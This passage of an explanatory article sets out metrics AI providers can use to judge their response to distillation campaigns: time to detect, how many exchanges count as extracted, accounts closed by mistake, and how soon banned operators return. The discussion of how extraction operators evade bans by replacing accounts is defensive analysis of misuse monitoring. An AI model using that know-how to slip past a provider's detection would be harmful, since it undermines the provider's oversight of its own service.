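| Accounts wrongly closed | Share of mistakes in a random sample of closures | 1 in 60 | A small sample gives a very rough estimate |
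| Return of the operator | Time until linked accounts appear | 2 hours | A return that nobody notices looks like success |

Published dates don't always allow these calculations. The campaign OpenAI reported lasted 27 days from the first observed activity to full disruption, but OpenAI's time to detect can't be calculated because the company hasn't said when it recognised the activity as extraction.

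A provider must decide which exchanges to count as lost. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days of June but counted 770,609 that passed through Zhipu's system for cleaning extracted reasoning. Either figure could be called the size of the campaign, so a provider should report total traffic and confirmed extraction separately and use the same definitions each time.

The provider shouldn't rely on appeals alone to count wrongly closed accounts. In the invented incident, only three appeals succeeded, but one mistake in a sample of 60 closures suggests about ten among all 615. The sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from the three already known to about 55. The provider should also measure how long it takes to correct a mistake. 机器之心 describes a security researcher who lost an account for reverse engineering and got it back 11 days later with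 an apology from OpenAI. A business whose product depends on the model might not survive such a delay.

The number of bans is weak evidence of whether an operator has gone away. According to 新智元, OpenAI wants distillers to get less material, pay more for it and work more slowly. Tens of thousands of bans a week could mean that OpenAI is achieving this, or that operators are replacing their accounts just as fast. OpenAI would have to track how soon each operator returns, how much each new account collects before a ban, and what that access costs to tell which is happening.
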